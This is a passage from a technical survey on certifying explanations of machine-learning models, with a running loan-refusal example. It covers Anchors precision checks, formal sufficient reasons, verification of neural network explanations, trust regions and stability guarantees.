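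The *Anchors* search raises the same problem. The guarantee that Ribeiro and colleagues cite for the bandit algorithm covers the choice of candidates in a single round, but a search may run for several rounds and check up to ten candidates in each. They also measured the precision of the finished rules on separate test data, for three datasets and three kinds of model. The average was above 95% in seven of the nine combinations, and 94.8% and 93.4% in the other two, both on the reoffending data. Even where the average is above 95%, many individual rules may fall below it. So a lender that uses *Anchors* to write its letters should treat the rule it finds as a candidate and test it afresh.

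A rule can pass even a fresh test while containing conditions that have nothing to do with the decision. If the lender added "and has a surname beginning with K" to its rule, the precision would hardly change. *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) found that rules from *Anchors* often included irrelevant features. This could be checked because a decision tree reaches its answer by testing a few features in sequence, which shows which ones it used. A tester can look for unnecessary conditions by dropping one at a time and repeating the test. If the shorter rule also passes, the dropped condition was not needed to reach the required precision.

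### How the choice of D changes the answer

In the 1,000-application test, 22 applicants met both conditions and still got their loans. Suppose they all had the same thing in common, which is that they offered a house as security. The model approves anyone who does so, and otherwise the rule has no exceptions. The refused applicant offered no house. The rule's precision then depends entirely on how often D includes such an offer:

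| Reference distribution, D | Matching applications that offer a house | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's applicants | 2.2% | 97.8% |
| Next year's applicants, if the lender advertises secured loans to people in debt | 12% | 88% |
| Near-copies of this application (σ = 3) | 4.7% | 95.3% |
| Looser copies (σ = 1) | 26.9% | 73.1% |
| Every combination of yes and no equally likely (σ = 0) | 50% | 50% |

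The model and the rule are the same in every row, and so is the applicant. (As before, σ sets how closely the altered applications resemble the original.)

Researchers often use uniformly random inputs (the last row) because they are easy to generate. *Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming* (2024), for example, measured precision on 25 datasets with 1,000 such inputs per explanation. Wang and colleagues argue for sampling from the distribution of real inputs (the first row). They reason that a model learns from realistic data, so good performance on that data implies nothing about improbable inputs, and that we may not care how the model classifies an applicant who could not exist. Their method estimates the distribution with a probabilistic circuit, a type of model that makes probability calculations fast. The guarantee then also depends on how accurate that estimate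 is.

I expect most applicants to care about people like themselves, which favours testing on real applications. Unlikely inputs can still reveal things that real ones don't, such as a hidden weight on the box for the loan that is not yet on sale. To test which parts of a photograph made a network answer "beagle", Ribeiro and colleagues kept those parts and pasted another image over the rest. They admit that the results are bizarre, but the network was still confident when the dog had no legs or was underwater, so its answer evidently didn't depend on the legs or the setting.

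How the tester produces matching applications also affects D. The tester can draw real applications and discard those that don't meet the conditions, or take any application and overwrite the two facts in the rule. For tables, *Anchors* fixes the two facts in the rule and draws the other eighteen together, which preserves the connections among those eighteen but can break their connection with the two in the rule. For example, a row from someone who owes nothing could end up with a debt ratio of 52% while the "total debts" box still contains a zero.

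In *Constraint-Driven Explanations for Black Box ML Models* (2022), Shrotri, Narodytska and colleagues let the user exclude such cases by writing restrictions as logical formulas. Software then samples uniformly, or almost uniformly, from the combinations that satisfy them. They tested this on a model that predicts whether a bank's client will open a savings deposit after a marketing call. A client whom the bank has never called cannot have a "time since last call" or an "outcome of last call". Without restrictions, LIME-style explanations for such clients often listed these features among the five most important. The features disappeared when the restrictions were applied and sampling was limited to such clients.

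The explanations' average fidelity was 0.90 without restrictions, 0.89 with the consistency rules alone, and 0.98 when the user also limited the population to clients who had never received a call. In a second example, about the incomes of men without a college degree, narrowing the population further raised fidelity from 0.68 to 0.98. Excluding impossible inputs made the question more sensible, but the gains in fidelity came from asking about a narrower group. Trying several populations and reporting the best one is another search, so the final choice needs a fresh sample too. Sampling uniformly from the possible combinations still gives a rare type of client the same weight as a common one.

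### Checking Anchors by counting

*Anchors* reports an estimated precision with each rule. In *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting* (2019), Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues checked these estimates by counting inputs. They used binarized neural networks, whose weights are all −1 or 1, because software can translate the whole network into a logical formula. They combined this formula with others for the rule and the permitted inputs, then calculated precision as the number of permitted inputs that match the rule and get the same answer, divided by the number that match the rule.

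Exact counting was infeasible even for these small networks, with about 25 neurons per layer, so the researchers used an approximate counter called ApproxMC3. Its formal guarantee at their settings allowed each count to be wrong by a factor of up to 1.8, but earlier studies had found typical errors of about 4%. They computed rules for 300 inputs from each of three datasets, and *Anchors* reported an average precision of about 0.99 on all three. The table compares this figure with the precision calculated from the counts, first over all combinations of features and then over inputs that differed from the original in at most half of the features outside the rule.

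| Dataset | Average gap, all combinations | Average gap, inputs nearer the original |
|---|---|---|
| Loans (Lending Club) | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Income | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Reoffending | 0.25 | 0.21 |

On the income data, a reported 99% therefore corresponded to roughly 65% over all combinations. Narodytska and colleagues conclude that the estimates are too optimistic. I think part of the gap arises because *Anchors* drew its samples from real rows of data, while the counts gave every permitted combination the same weight. The house-as-security example shows that this difference alone can move a precision from 97.8% to 50%. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of this change of D from the effect of errors in the search.

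In *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) applied a stricter standard to models made of many decision trees by checking whether each *Anchors* rule had any exception among all possible inputs. More than 99% of the rules had one on two of the five datasets, and more than 80% on two others, but only 3% on the loan data. A rule with a claimed precision of 95% can have exceptions, so these figures do not refute the claim. Some of the exceptions are still hard to dismiss. For a pit viper that the model classified as a reptile, *Anchors* gave the rule "no hair, no milk, no teeth, no fins", which also fits a toad in the same dataset that the model classifies as an amphibian.

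Counting requires a formula for the model, which a tester with black-box access doesn't have but may not need. Shrotri and colleagues later ran their sampling method on 150 of the same test problems. It offered the same kind of probabilistic guarantee as the approximate counter and was 7.5 times faster on average. The method first checks whether the score is clearly below an acceptable threshold and stops if it is. This would suit a certifier well, since a rejected explanation doesn't need an exact score.

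### Explanations with weights

Koriche and colleagues extend the sampling approach to linear explanations, which, unlike rules, show how much each feature matters. These explanations give weights to at most k features. In one of their examples, a customer's 8% interest rate is the sum of −3 points for a low debt ratio and +11 for a short credit history. The contributions must add up to the model's output for this customer, a requirement they call anchoring (unrelated to the *Anchors* method).

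For a yes-or-no model, the relevance error is still one minus the precision, but "matching" now means having the same weighted total as the original input. Computing this error exactly is intractable for neural networks in general. Estimating it during a search is also awkward, because each candidate explanation has its own set of matching inputs and so needs its own sample. Koriche and colleagues instead search for an explanation with a low fidelity error, which is the average squared difference between the explanation's output and the model's over D, divided by four. The same sample from D can then be used for every candidate.

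The two errors are connected by the inequality

$$\text{relevance error}\;\le\;(1+e^{-\sigma})^{k}\times\text{fidelity error}.$$

On the matching inputs, an anchored explanation outputs exactly the prediction being explained, so its average error there is the relevance error. If these inputs make up a share p of D, they contribute p times the relevance error to the fidelity error. The remaining inputs can't contribute less than zero, so the relevance error is at most the fidelity error divided by p. In this family of distributions, each feature independently keeps its original value with probability 1/(1 + e^−σ), so an altered input keeps all k of the explanation's features with probability at least (1 + e^−σ)^−k. Every such input matches, so p is at least (1 + e^−σ)^−k.

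With four features and σ = 0, the factor is 2⁴ = 16, so guaranteeing 95% precision requires a fidelity error of about 0.003 or less. At σ = 3 the factor is only about 1.21, and a fidelity error of 0.041 is enough. A low enough fidelity error guarantees high precision, but a high fidelity error doesn't imply low precision, because an explanation can fail on inputs that don't match while being right about nearly all those that do.

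Koriche and colleagues also prove a sampling guarantee that holds for every permitted explanation at once, so it still applies to an explanation found by searching. With five weights, 100 features and 95% confidence, estimating the fidelity error to within 0.1 takes about 2.9 million samples. At σ = 3, even an explanation with no error on that sample would have a guaranteed precision of only about 87%. A certifier would do better to use the fidelity error to find an explanation and then test its precision on a few hundred fresh matching inputs.

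They compared their method with LIME and with MAPLE, which also fits a linear formula around the input but uses a random forest to weight the neighbours. They tested neural networks trained on 16 datasets, with ten inputs from each, a limit of five features, 5,000 samples and σ = 1. MAPLE often exceeded the feature limit, using an average of 598 features on one medical dataset, and its formula did not match the model's prediction in 84% of the 160 cases. LIME kept to five features, but its formula did not match the prediction in any of the 160 cases. In seven of the 80 classification cases, LIME's error was greater than 1, where the two classes are labelled −1 and +1.

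LIME sometimes had the lower fidelity error because its explanation did not have to agree with the model on the input being explained. The exact version of Koriche and colleagues' method had a lower relevance error than LIME on 15 of the 16 datasets and the same error on the other. (They did not measure MAPLE's relevance error.) On credit approvals, the average precision was 99.3% for their method and 95.7% for LIME. On Nomao, a dataset with 149 yes-or-no features, their method averaged 77.5% and LIME 59.5%.

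LIME was not designed to minimise this error, so its worse result is unsurprising. For a certificate, the absolute figures matter more than the comparison. The better method's average precision reached 95% on only one of the eight classification datasets, credit approval. On the other seven, a certifier would usually have to allow more than five features, accept a lower q, or choose a D closer to the original input.

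## Proving a stated reason from the model itself

A sampling test always leaves some chance that the tester missed the exceptions. Someone with white-box access, who can read the model's weights and internal computation, can search for exceptions directly. They translate the model into formulas, then add the two conditions of the lender's rule and the requirement that the answer is "approve". A solver then either finds an application that meets both conditions and still gets approved, or proves that none exists. Anyone can confirm an exception by submitting that application to the model. A proof that there are no exceptions means the rule's precision is 100%.

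Such a proof simplifies the certificate. The precision is 100% for last year's applicants, next year's, and every other reference distribution D, so nobody has to defend a choice of D. The certificate also has no confidence level, because the proof doesn't rely on a sample. If the solver finds only absurd exceptions, the tester can exclude impossible applications, as in sampling. *Logic-Based Explainability* (Marques-Silva, 2024) describes explanations restricted in this way.

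### Finding a reason by deletion

A solver can also find a reason when nobody has proposed one. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, define a sufficient reason for the prediction f(x) as a set of features S such that

$$f(x_S;\,z_{\bar S})=f(x)\quad\text{for every possible input } z .$$

The left side is the model's answer when the features in S keep their values from x and the others take theirs from z. Many researchers call such a set an abductive explanation, usually only if it contains no unnecessary feature. The definition fixes exact values, so it would cover applicants with a debt ratio of 52% but not those with 51%. Marques-Silva describes an extension that replaces each exact value with a range for which the proof still holds, giving rules more like the lender's.

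The usual way to find a sufficient reason is the deletion algorithm. It starts with every feature fixed, which is trivially sufficient. It then frees one feature at a time and uses the solver to search for a counterexample, meaning values of the free features that change the prediction. If the solver finds one, the algorithm fixes the feature again. Otherwise, the feature stays free.

Suppose the lender used a tiny model that gives 3 points for a debt ratio above 45%, 2 for a missed payment, 2 for low savings and 1 for a job held for less than a year. It refuses anyone with 5 points or more. The refused applicant has high debts, a missed payment, low savings and a long-held job, and so scores 7. To look for a counterexample, the solver only has to give each free feature zero points, the lowest possible.

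| Feature freed | Features still fixed | Lowest possible score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job | Debt ratio, missed payment, savings | 7 | No counterexample, so it stays free |
| Savings | Debt ratio, missed payment | 5 | No counterexample, so it stays free |
| Missed payment | Debt ratio | 3 | Counterexample, so the algorithm fixes it again |
| Debt ratio | Missed payment | 2 | Counterexample, so the algorithm fixes it again |

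The algorithm returns the debt ratio and the missed payment, the two facts in the lender's letter. With twenty features it would need twenty queries, although there are about a million subsets. One pass is enough because a counterexample to one set of fixed features is also a counterexample to every smaller set inside it, so a feature the algorithm had to keep stays necessary as it drops others. The result is minimal, meaning that removing any feature would break the guarantee, but some other sufficient reason may be shorter.

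### One refusal, several valid reasons

If the algorithm had freed the missed payment before the savings, it would have returned the debt ratio and the low savings, which also add up to 5 points. Both reasons are correct, and a solver can prove either. Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva (2023) point out in *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* that in larger models, the number of minimal reasons for one prediction can grow exponentially with the number of features. A proof shows that the stated reason is enough for the refusal, not that it is the only one. An applicant who clears up the missed payment could still be refused for the debt ratio and low savings.

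A fuller certificate could list all the minimal reasons, or at least the features that appear in every one (here, the debt ratio) and those that appear in none (the job). Izza and colleagues also describe an attribution that scores each feature by the share of minimal reasons that include it. The debt ratio would score 100%, the missed payment and the savings 50% each, and the job zero.

SHAP scores can conflict with the reasons proved from a model. Marques-Silva gives the example of a small tree with three features that outputs ½ whenever the first feature is 1, whatever the others are. For one such input, the first feature alone is the only minimal reason, but its SHAP score is exactly 0, while the other two features score −0.0625 and −0.25. The zero is calculated correctly, because the first feature's effects on the average output cancel out, but a reader who takes it to mean that the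 feature played no part would be misled.

### Certainty makes reasons long

Exact reasons are often long. Izza and colleagues measured how much shorter these reasons become if they only have to hold for 95% of the combinations of the other features. The tests used random forests, models made of many decision trees, trained on 17 datasets. The table shows averages for five of the datasets.

| Dataset | Features in the data | Features in an exact reason | Features in a 95% reason | Time to shorten it |
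|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 21 | 12.3 | 3.2 | 5.4 s |
| Ionosphere (radar signals) | 34 | 21.5 | 2.9 | 6.6 s |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 11 | 5.6 | 3.6 | 0.8 s |
| Lending | 9 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 0.2 s |
| Parity (artificial) | 10 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 0.4 s |

On the credit data, the last few percentage points of certainty required about nine extra conditions. An applicant could remember three conditions but probably not twelve. The exact reasons were quick to compute, averaging about two seconds on the slowest dataset.

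The shorter reasons have problems that the exact proof avoided. Izza and colleagues count every combination of feature values equally, so their 95% may not hold for real applicants. For random forests, they also estimate the reasons' precision by sampling, so the estimate holds only at a stated confidence level. Their algorithm divides the permitted chance of error by the number of features, because it runs a separate test for each one.

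For binarized neural networks that tell two handwritten digits apart, they required 99% precision and estimated it by approximate counting. The average reason shrank from 19–30 pixels to 9–13. This took between 28 seconds and almost six minutes on average, depending on the pair of digits. For the slowest pair, 0 and 8, 11 of the 100 attempts timed out.

### When an extra condition lowers the precision

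It seems natural that adding a condition to a rule should make it more reliable. This is true of exact reasons but not of probabilistic ones. Take a model with two yes-or-no features, A and B, that outputs 0 only when A = 1 and B = 0, and outputs 1 otherwise. The input to explain is A = 1, B = 1, for which the output is 1. If all four inputs are equally likely, the precision of each possible reason is as follows:

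| Features fixed | Matching inputs | Matching inputs with output 1 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| A = 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B = 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| A = 1 and B = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Fixing A lowers the precision from 0.75 to 0.5 because it leaves only the half of the inputs that contains the exception. The same could happen with the lender's model, which might refuse 96% of applicants with high debts but only 80% of those who also have a long-held job. Adding the job to the rule would then make the rule less precise, even though the refused applicant does have a long-held job.

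Deletion therefore no longer guarantees a minimal result. Suppose the required precision is 0.7. The algorithm starts with both features fixed, frees B, finds a precision of 0.5, and fixes B again. It then frees A, finds a precision of 1, and returns "B = 1". But B is unnecessary, because fixing nothing gives a precision of 0.75. A second pass would catch this. Repeating the passes until no single feature can be freed produces what Izza and colleagues call a locally minimal reason, although it might still be possible to free two or more features together. They cite an earlier experiment on decision trees in which 99.8% of locally minimal reasons were fully minimal.

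A certifier can tolerate this failure because the reason found by deletion still has the required precision. The only guarantee lost is that the reason contains nothing superfluous.

### Which models make the search hard

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The table summarises results that Bassan and colleagues and Marques-Silva prove or report. "Hard" means that the problem is not tractable unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

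| Task | One decision tree | Ensemble of trees | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a minimal exact reason | Tractable | Hard | Hard |
| Find the shortest exact reason | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Find a minimal 95% reason for one prediction | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Find a minimal set of features that settles 95% of predictions on average | Tractable if the features are independent | Tractable if D is a list of records | Tractable if D is a list of records |

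Even for a decision tree, which is about as readable as a model can be, lowering the required probability from 100% to 95% makes the explanation shorter but turns a tractable search for it into a hard one. This happens because a set of features that fails the requirement can now contain a smaller set that meets it.

Checking a reason that someone else supplies can also be hard. *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* (2024) reports that checking an exact reason over all possible inputs is co-NP-complete. One counterexample refutes a reason, but there may be no short way to show that none exists. Checking the reason against a list of records takes time proportional to the length of the list. All these results describe the worst case, and Marques-Silva stresses that solvers often do far better. The random forests above are classed as "hard", but finding their exact reasons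 took seconds.

The last row of the table is the new result from Bassan and colleagues. They consider a single set of features for the whole model and average its precision over all the inputs it might have to explain:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\Pr_{z\sim D}\big(f(z)=f(x)\;\big|\;z_S=x_S\big)\Big]\ge q .$$

This is the chance that two random applicants who agree on the features in S get the same decision. Fixing another feature never lowers it, because splitting applicants into smaller groups can only make the decisions within each group more uniform on average. In the model with features A and B, fixing nothing gives 0.625, fixing either feature gives 0.75, and fixing both gives 1. A failed deletion again rules out all the smaller sets, which restores the deletion algorithm's guarantee.

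A lender could use this to certify that six of its twenty features determine 95% of its decisions. That would be useful to a regulator but less so to a refused applicant. Every disagreement pairs one refused applicant with one approved applicant, so each group accounts for half of the 5% error. If the lender refuses 18% of applicants, an overall figure of exactly 95% means about 97% for approved applicants and only 86% for refused ones.

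### Guaranteeing the estimate as well as the decision

In the points table, the applicant scored 7, but the debt ratio and missed payment alone guarantee only 5, the lowest score that leads to a refusal. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* changes the deletion algorithm to find reasons with a stronger guarantee. The solver finds the worst score among all inputs that match the proposed reason, rather than checking whether any counterexample exists. The algorithm drops a feature only if this score still meets a chosen threshold. If the lender wanted the reason to guarantee at least 6 points, it would have to include the low savings too.

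Adding a feature can never make the worst score worse, because it only removes inputs from consideration. One pass of deletion therefore gives a minimal result, as it does for ordinary exact reasons.

The experiments used boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees. For emails that the model classified as spam, its average confidence was 92%. Ordinary exact reasons used an average of 13 of the 57 features and guaranteed a confidence of only 52%. When the worst score had to be at least 75% of the original score, the reasons grew to 19 features and guaranteed 89%. For between 1% and 34% of predictions, depending on the dataset and class, the solver improved the worst case without making the reason longer.

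This is a more useful guarantee for a loan applicant than the bare decision. An applicant who is told "These facts keep your estimate above 35%" knows that their estimate is well above the 25% limit, whatever the rest of the form contains.

### The largest neural networks so far

Proofs for neural networks usually cover a much smaller set of inputs. The solver fixes some pixels and lets each of the others change by at most a small amount, ε. Marques-Silva calls these explanations "distance-restricted". They don't show that the fixed pixels are enough to guarantee the prediction whatever the rest of the image contains. A similar proof for the lender would show that the debt ratio and missed payment lead to refusal as long as every other fact stays close to its current value, which is a much weaker claim than the one in the letter.

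The largest network with published results of this kind appears to be one in De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*. It has about 17.2 million parameters and 230,000 activations, the non-linear steps that make verification difficult. On images of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the standard procedure took about four hours per image. It kept an average of 452 of the 784 pixels, but only because the solver ran out of time on each of them without finding a counterexample.

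De Palma and colleagues separately report pixels left undecided when the solver times out, and let them vary in later queries, which makes counterexamples easier to find. Their version took about 74 minutes per image, found counterexamples for an average of 207 pixels and left 249 undecided. On small colour photographs it took almost two hours, compared with seven for the standard procedure. These averages come from only three images per dataset. The division into "proved irrelevant", "counterexample found" and "undecided" would suit a certificate well, since a feature should not count as part of the reason merely because the solver timed out.

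Checking features one at a time is slow, but features that can each be freed separately can't always be freed together. In the points table, the refusal survives if either the missed payment or the savings is free, but not if both are. To free several features safely at once, *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) calculates an upper limit on how much each feature could contribute to changing the decision. It frees a group only if the limits add up to no more than the available margin. The applicant has 7 points and the refusal needs 5, so the margin is 2. The limit is 0 for the job and 2 for the savings, so those two can be freed together, but the missed payment can't be freed with them.

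The limits are cautious, so the method may keep pixels that don't matter, but it never frees one that does. On one network for handwritten digits, Boumazouza and colleagues ran it before an exact solver, which reduced the average reason from 160 pixels to 114 and the time from 57 seconds to 34. On one of the two networks for road signs, the reasons were slightly longer than with the exact solver alone. Boumazouza and colleagues also report the first formal explanations for a ResNet, a deeper type of image network, trained on small colour photographs.

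Another approach is to prove the reason on a smaller network. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) builds this network as an abstraction of the original, so that a reason sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. The algorithm then gradually enlarges the network, which lets it shorten the reason.

A lender could also choose a model that is easier to verify. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) covers models that run a separate small network on each feature and add up the results. A solver can examine each network separately, and the number of queries grows only logarithmically. According to the paper, however, verification queries "do not yet scale to state-of-the-art models". This limit matters more for images and text than for loans, because a solver can easily verify a forest of decision trees with twenty features.

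### Who checks the solver

A counterexample is easy to check, because anyone can run it through the model. Ignatiev and colleagues had their solver list several counterexamples to a faulty rule, which shows when the rule fails and how to repair it. But if the solver reports that no counterexample exists, the reader has to trust the solver. Solvers are complicated and may contain bugs, and solvers for neural networks often work with rounded numbers. The formulas must also match the model the lender runs, including any rounding in its software.

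One way to reduce the trust needed is to verify the explanation algorithm itself. *Certified Logic-Based Explainable AI* does this with Coq for monotonic models, in which raising a feature can only push the prediction in one direction. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) explains how deletion works for these models. To test whether a feature can be free, the algorithm runs the model twice, once with all the free features at their lowest values and once with them at their highest. If both runs give the original prediction, so does every combination of values in between. With twenty features, this takes forty runs of the model and no solver.

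The Coq proof also extends to a larger family called stable classifiers. Coq can turn the proof into a program, so the code that produces the explanation is the code that was proved correct. The lender would still have to show that its model is monotonic, for example by training it so that a higher debt ratio can never lower the estimate. Marques-Silva leaves certifying explanations for other kinds of model to future research. Until then, a certifier can use a solver that writes out a proof of each negative answer, which a much smaller program can check.

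### Proving the label instead of the reason

None of these proofs shows that the refused applicant would have defaulted. *Proofs as Explanations* (Blum, Hanneke, Pabbaraju and Saless, 2025) uses known cases to prove such a label. The proof holds only if at most b of the training examples are wrong and the true rule belongs to a known class, such as linear classifiers, which separate two groups with a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions.

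Suppose b is zero and there are only two features, the debt ratio and the number of months since a missed payment. The applicant is at (52%, 7 months). Three past borrowers at (45%, 4), (60%, 5) and (52%, 12) all defaulted, and the applicant lies inside the triangle they form. No straight line can put all three borrowers on the "default" side and the applicant on the other, so these three records are enough to prove that the applicant would default if the true rule is linear. With d features, d + 1 examples are always enough if the applicant lies inside the region spanned by past defaulters, or d if the dividing line must pass through the origin. For the lender's twenty features, the proof would need at most 21 borrowers, however many thousands are on file.

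Other classes of rule need far more examples. If exactly one of n possible inputs is positive, proving which one it is can require showing that all the other n − 1 are negative. The proof also needs more examples if the data may contain errors. Allowing for one wrong record at least doubles the worst case for linear classifiers, from 21 borrowers to 42 or more.

The assumptions are hard to defend for loans. Two people with identical files can have different outcomes because one falls ill or loses a job, so no rule based on the files can be right every time. The proof would also reveal other borrowers' records to the applicant. Such a proof is better suited to problems where the features determine the answer. Even there, it does not explain the model, because the three borrowers' records would prove the same label whether the model used the debt ratio or the applicant's surname.

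## How far an explanation carries beyond its own case

Unlike the lender's rule, LIME's formula for the refused applicant does not show which other applications it covers. The applicant may pay off some debt and reapply, or a relative with a similar file may wonder whether the same reasons apply to them. Researchers have developed certificates for how far an input can change before its explanation stops matching the model. For explanations that highlight a few features, other certificates cover how much more of the input can be given to the model before its answer changes.

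### The largest cube in which an explanation holds

Dhurandhar and colleagues take the explanation made for one input, apply it to other inputs, and measure how well it reproduces the model there. If g(x) is the model's output and e(x) the explanation's, the fidelity at x is

$$f(x)=1-|g(x)-e(x)| .$$

For an application on which LIME's formula gives 36% and the model gives 31%, the fidelity is 0.95. The trust region is the largest cube around the original input in which the fidelity never falls below a threshold θ. The cube's half-width w is how far each feature may move in either direction, so the features need a common scale. Because the cube gives every feature the same room, one sensitive feature can make the whole region small. (The method could also use boxes with a different width for each feature, with more bookkeeping.)

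Most of the experiments set θ to 0.75, which would be too loose for the lender. That setting allows the formula to be wrong by 25 percentage points, so where the formula gives 38%, the model could give anything from 13% to 63%, a range that includes the 25% limit. With θ at 0.95, the range would be 33% to 43%, all above the limit, so the decision would be the same throughout.

The search algorithm, Ecertify, tests cubes of different half-widths in turn. Suppose it has tested a half-width of 0.1 and found no violation, meaning no input with a fidelity below θ. It then doubles the half-width to 0.2 and searches only the space between the two cubes, using up to Q queries. If it finds a violation there, it measures how far that input is from the original on each feature that falls outside the inner cube, and the smallest of these distances becomes the upper limit for the half-width. If that limit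 is 0.16, the next attempt is 0.13, halfway between 0.1 and 0.16. After a fixed number of attempts (ten in the experiments), it returns the largest cube in which it found no violation.

Dhurandhar and colleagues compare three ways to choose which inputs to query. Uniform sampling picks them uniformly at random. The incremental strategy picks random centres and samples a small set of inputs around each, using more centres and smaller sets in each round. The adaptive strategy also starts with random centres, but after each batch it keeps only the half of the centres with the lowest fidelities nearby, which concentrates the queries where a violation seems most likely.

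### What a thousand queries can rule out

The claim covers every point in the cube, but the search only tries some of them. Suppose a region ought to fail because its lowest fidelity is below θ by at least a margin ε. Let F be the share of the region where the fidelity is within ε of that lowest value. Any query that lands there exposes the failure, and Q uniform queries all miss with probability (1 − F)^Q. The chance of catching the failure is therefore at least

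$$1-e^{-QF}.$$

With 1,000 queries and F = 0.5%, the chance of wrongly certifying the region is at most e^−5, or 0.7%. With F = 0.01%, the bound is e^−0.1, or 90%, which is almost worthless. F can easily be this small. For example, a violation that occurs only when four features are all in the top tenth of their ranges fills 0.01% of the cube, and reducing the chance of missing it to 5% would take about 30,000 uniform queries. The other two strategies have similar bounds, but there F is the share of a cloud around a good centre, which can be much larger.

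F is unknown because the lowest fidelity in the region is unknown. Dhurandhar and colleagues estimate F by smoothing the sampled fidelities into a curve (kernel density estimation). For the lowest fidelity, they use either the lowest one sampled, which is slightly optimistic, or θ itself. Using θ is conservative, as they describe it, only if the region meets the threshold, which is what they are trying to determine. The probability on the certificate is therefore an estimate.

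They tested this estimate on an artificial function whose correct half-width was 1 divided by the number of features. With 10,000 queries per region, the average estimated half-widths were within 17% of the correct value for anything from one to 10,000 features. For 10,000 features, the three strategies took between 5 and 113 seconds, compared with 73 minutes for an adapted optimisation toolbox.

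The 17% error came from the incremental strategy with ten features, which certified an average half-width of 0.117 when the correct value was 0.1. Cubes of that size contain violations, but the estimated probability for this setting was 100%. On this function, fidelity is lowest at two opposite corners of the cube, and at a half-width of 0.117 the violating regions there fill about one part in 44 million of the cube's volume. A search using ten thousand uniform queries would find a violation about once in 4,400 attempts. The smoothed curve probably gives such rare fidelities far too much weight.

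Dhurandhar and colleagues also calculated the probability using extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, which does not require F. For ten features and 10,000 queries, this gave 65% for a variant of the incremental strategy and 32% for uniform sampling. The density estimate had given 100% for both, so a certificate would have to include the formula used to calculate its probability.

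The half-widths were nearly right partly because the search shrinks the cube cautiously after a violation. When the researchers tried less cautious rules, the search overestimated the half-width in high dimensions. Results also vary from run to run, so the researchers suggest averaging several runs. For a certificate, the smallest half-width would be safer, since the average can exceed a half-width at which one run found a violation.

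Some knowledge of the model can replace part of the sampling. If the model's output changes by at most l per unit of distance, and the explanation is a linear formula that is exact at the original input, with coefficients a, then the fidelity stays above θ up to a distance of

$$\frac{1-\theta}{\lVert a\rVert+l}.$$

With θ = 0.75 and both terms in the denominator equal to 1, the distance is 0.125. This part of the region needs no queries, and its guarantee is proven.

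### Trust regions on credit data

Dhurandhar and colleagues tested LIME and SHAP on two image datasets, a medical dataset, and HELOC, a set of applications for home equity credit with 23 features. LIME's trust regions were typically much larger than SHAP's. SHAP usually matches the model exactly on the input being explained, while LIME is somewhat less accurate there but fits nearby inputs better. For one credit applicant, LIME had a fidelity of 0.87 on the applicant's own file, and its explanation was based mainly on the average age of the credit accounts and the number in good standing. SHAP ranked an external risk score highest, and its explanation held over a smaller region. For another applicant, LIME's fidelity was below 0.75 even on the applicant's own file, so it had no trust region, while SHAP had one.

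An explanation can hold over a large region and still be uninformative. The statement "the estimate is about 38%" counts as an explanation under this definition, and with θ at 0.75 it would hold wherever the model's estimate stayed between 13% and 63%. The lender could guard against this by printing the half-width for such a constant next to the formula's, as it would print the overall refusal rate next to a rule's precision.

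A trust region can also save work, because cases inside it can share one explanation. On the credit data, the researchers computed explanations for only about a tenth of the applicants and used 80% fewer queries. However, they counted an applicant as inside a region if the top 60% of features, as ranked by LIME, fell within it, even if the rest did not. When they required 80%, almost no other applicants were inside. The shared explanations had a measured average fidelity above 0.75, but the region's guarantee does not cover applicants who are partly outside it.

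They also computed new explanations for people inside and outside 22 of the regions. Inside, the five most important features overlapped with those of the certified explanation by 85%, and the rank correlation was 0.74. Outside, the figures were 77% and 0.61. The relative with a similar file would therefore be somewhat more likely than a stranger to get the same reasons, but the stranger's reasons would not be very different.

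The method could extend to counterfactuals. A tester would apply the same change, such as cutting the debt ratio by eight points, to nearby refused applications and check whether it reverses those decisions too.

### When the model sees more than the highlighted features

Many attributions show only a set of highlighted features, without their scores. *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) gives an example in which a neural network classifies a photograph as a goldfish with 98.7% confidence. Given only the quarter of the picture that SHAP highlights, the network still predicts "goldfish" with 95.9% confidence. Revealing one more patch, 28 pixels square, changes the prediction to "axolotl".

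Let S be the highlighted set, and let x with subscript S be the input with every other feature blanked out. The explanation has hard stability with radius r if

$$f(x_{S\cup T})=f(x_S)\quad\text{for every set } T \text{ of at most } r \text{ further features.}$$

Stability is a weaker claim than a sufficient reason because it covers only inputs where each of the other features is either blank or at its real value, whereas a sufficient reason allows them to take any value. An explanation that highlights every feature is trivially stable, so a stability certificate should also state how many features the explanation highlights.

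The definition also does not require the highlighted features to produce the original prediction. If the lender's model approved the applicant when given only the debt ratio and the missed payment, and still approved when a few more features were added, the pair would be stable but useless as an explanation of the refusal. One query can rule this out by checking whether the model refuses the applicant when given only the highlighted features.

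For a loan form with twenty features, a tester can try every case. If two features are highlighted, there are 988 ways to reveal up to three of the others. For an image cut into 196 patches with 49 highlighted, there are about a quadrillion ways to reveal up to ten more, which is too many to try. But replacing hidden features with zeros, as Xue and colleagues do, is easier to justify for images. On a loan form, a zero for the debt-to-income ratio describes someone with no debts, not someone whose ratio is hidden.

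### A proof for a smoothed model

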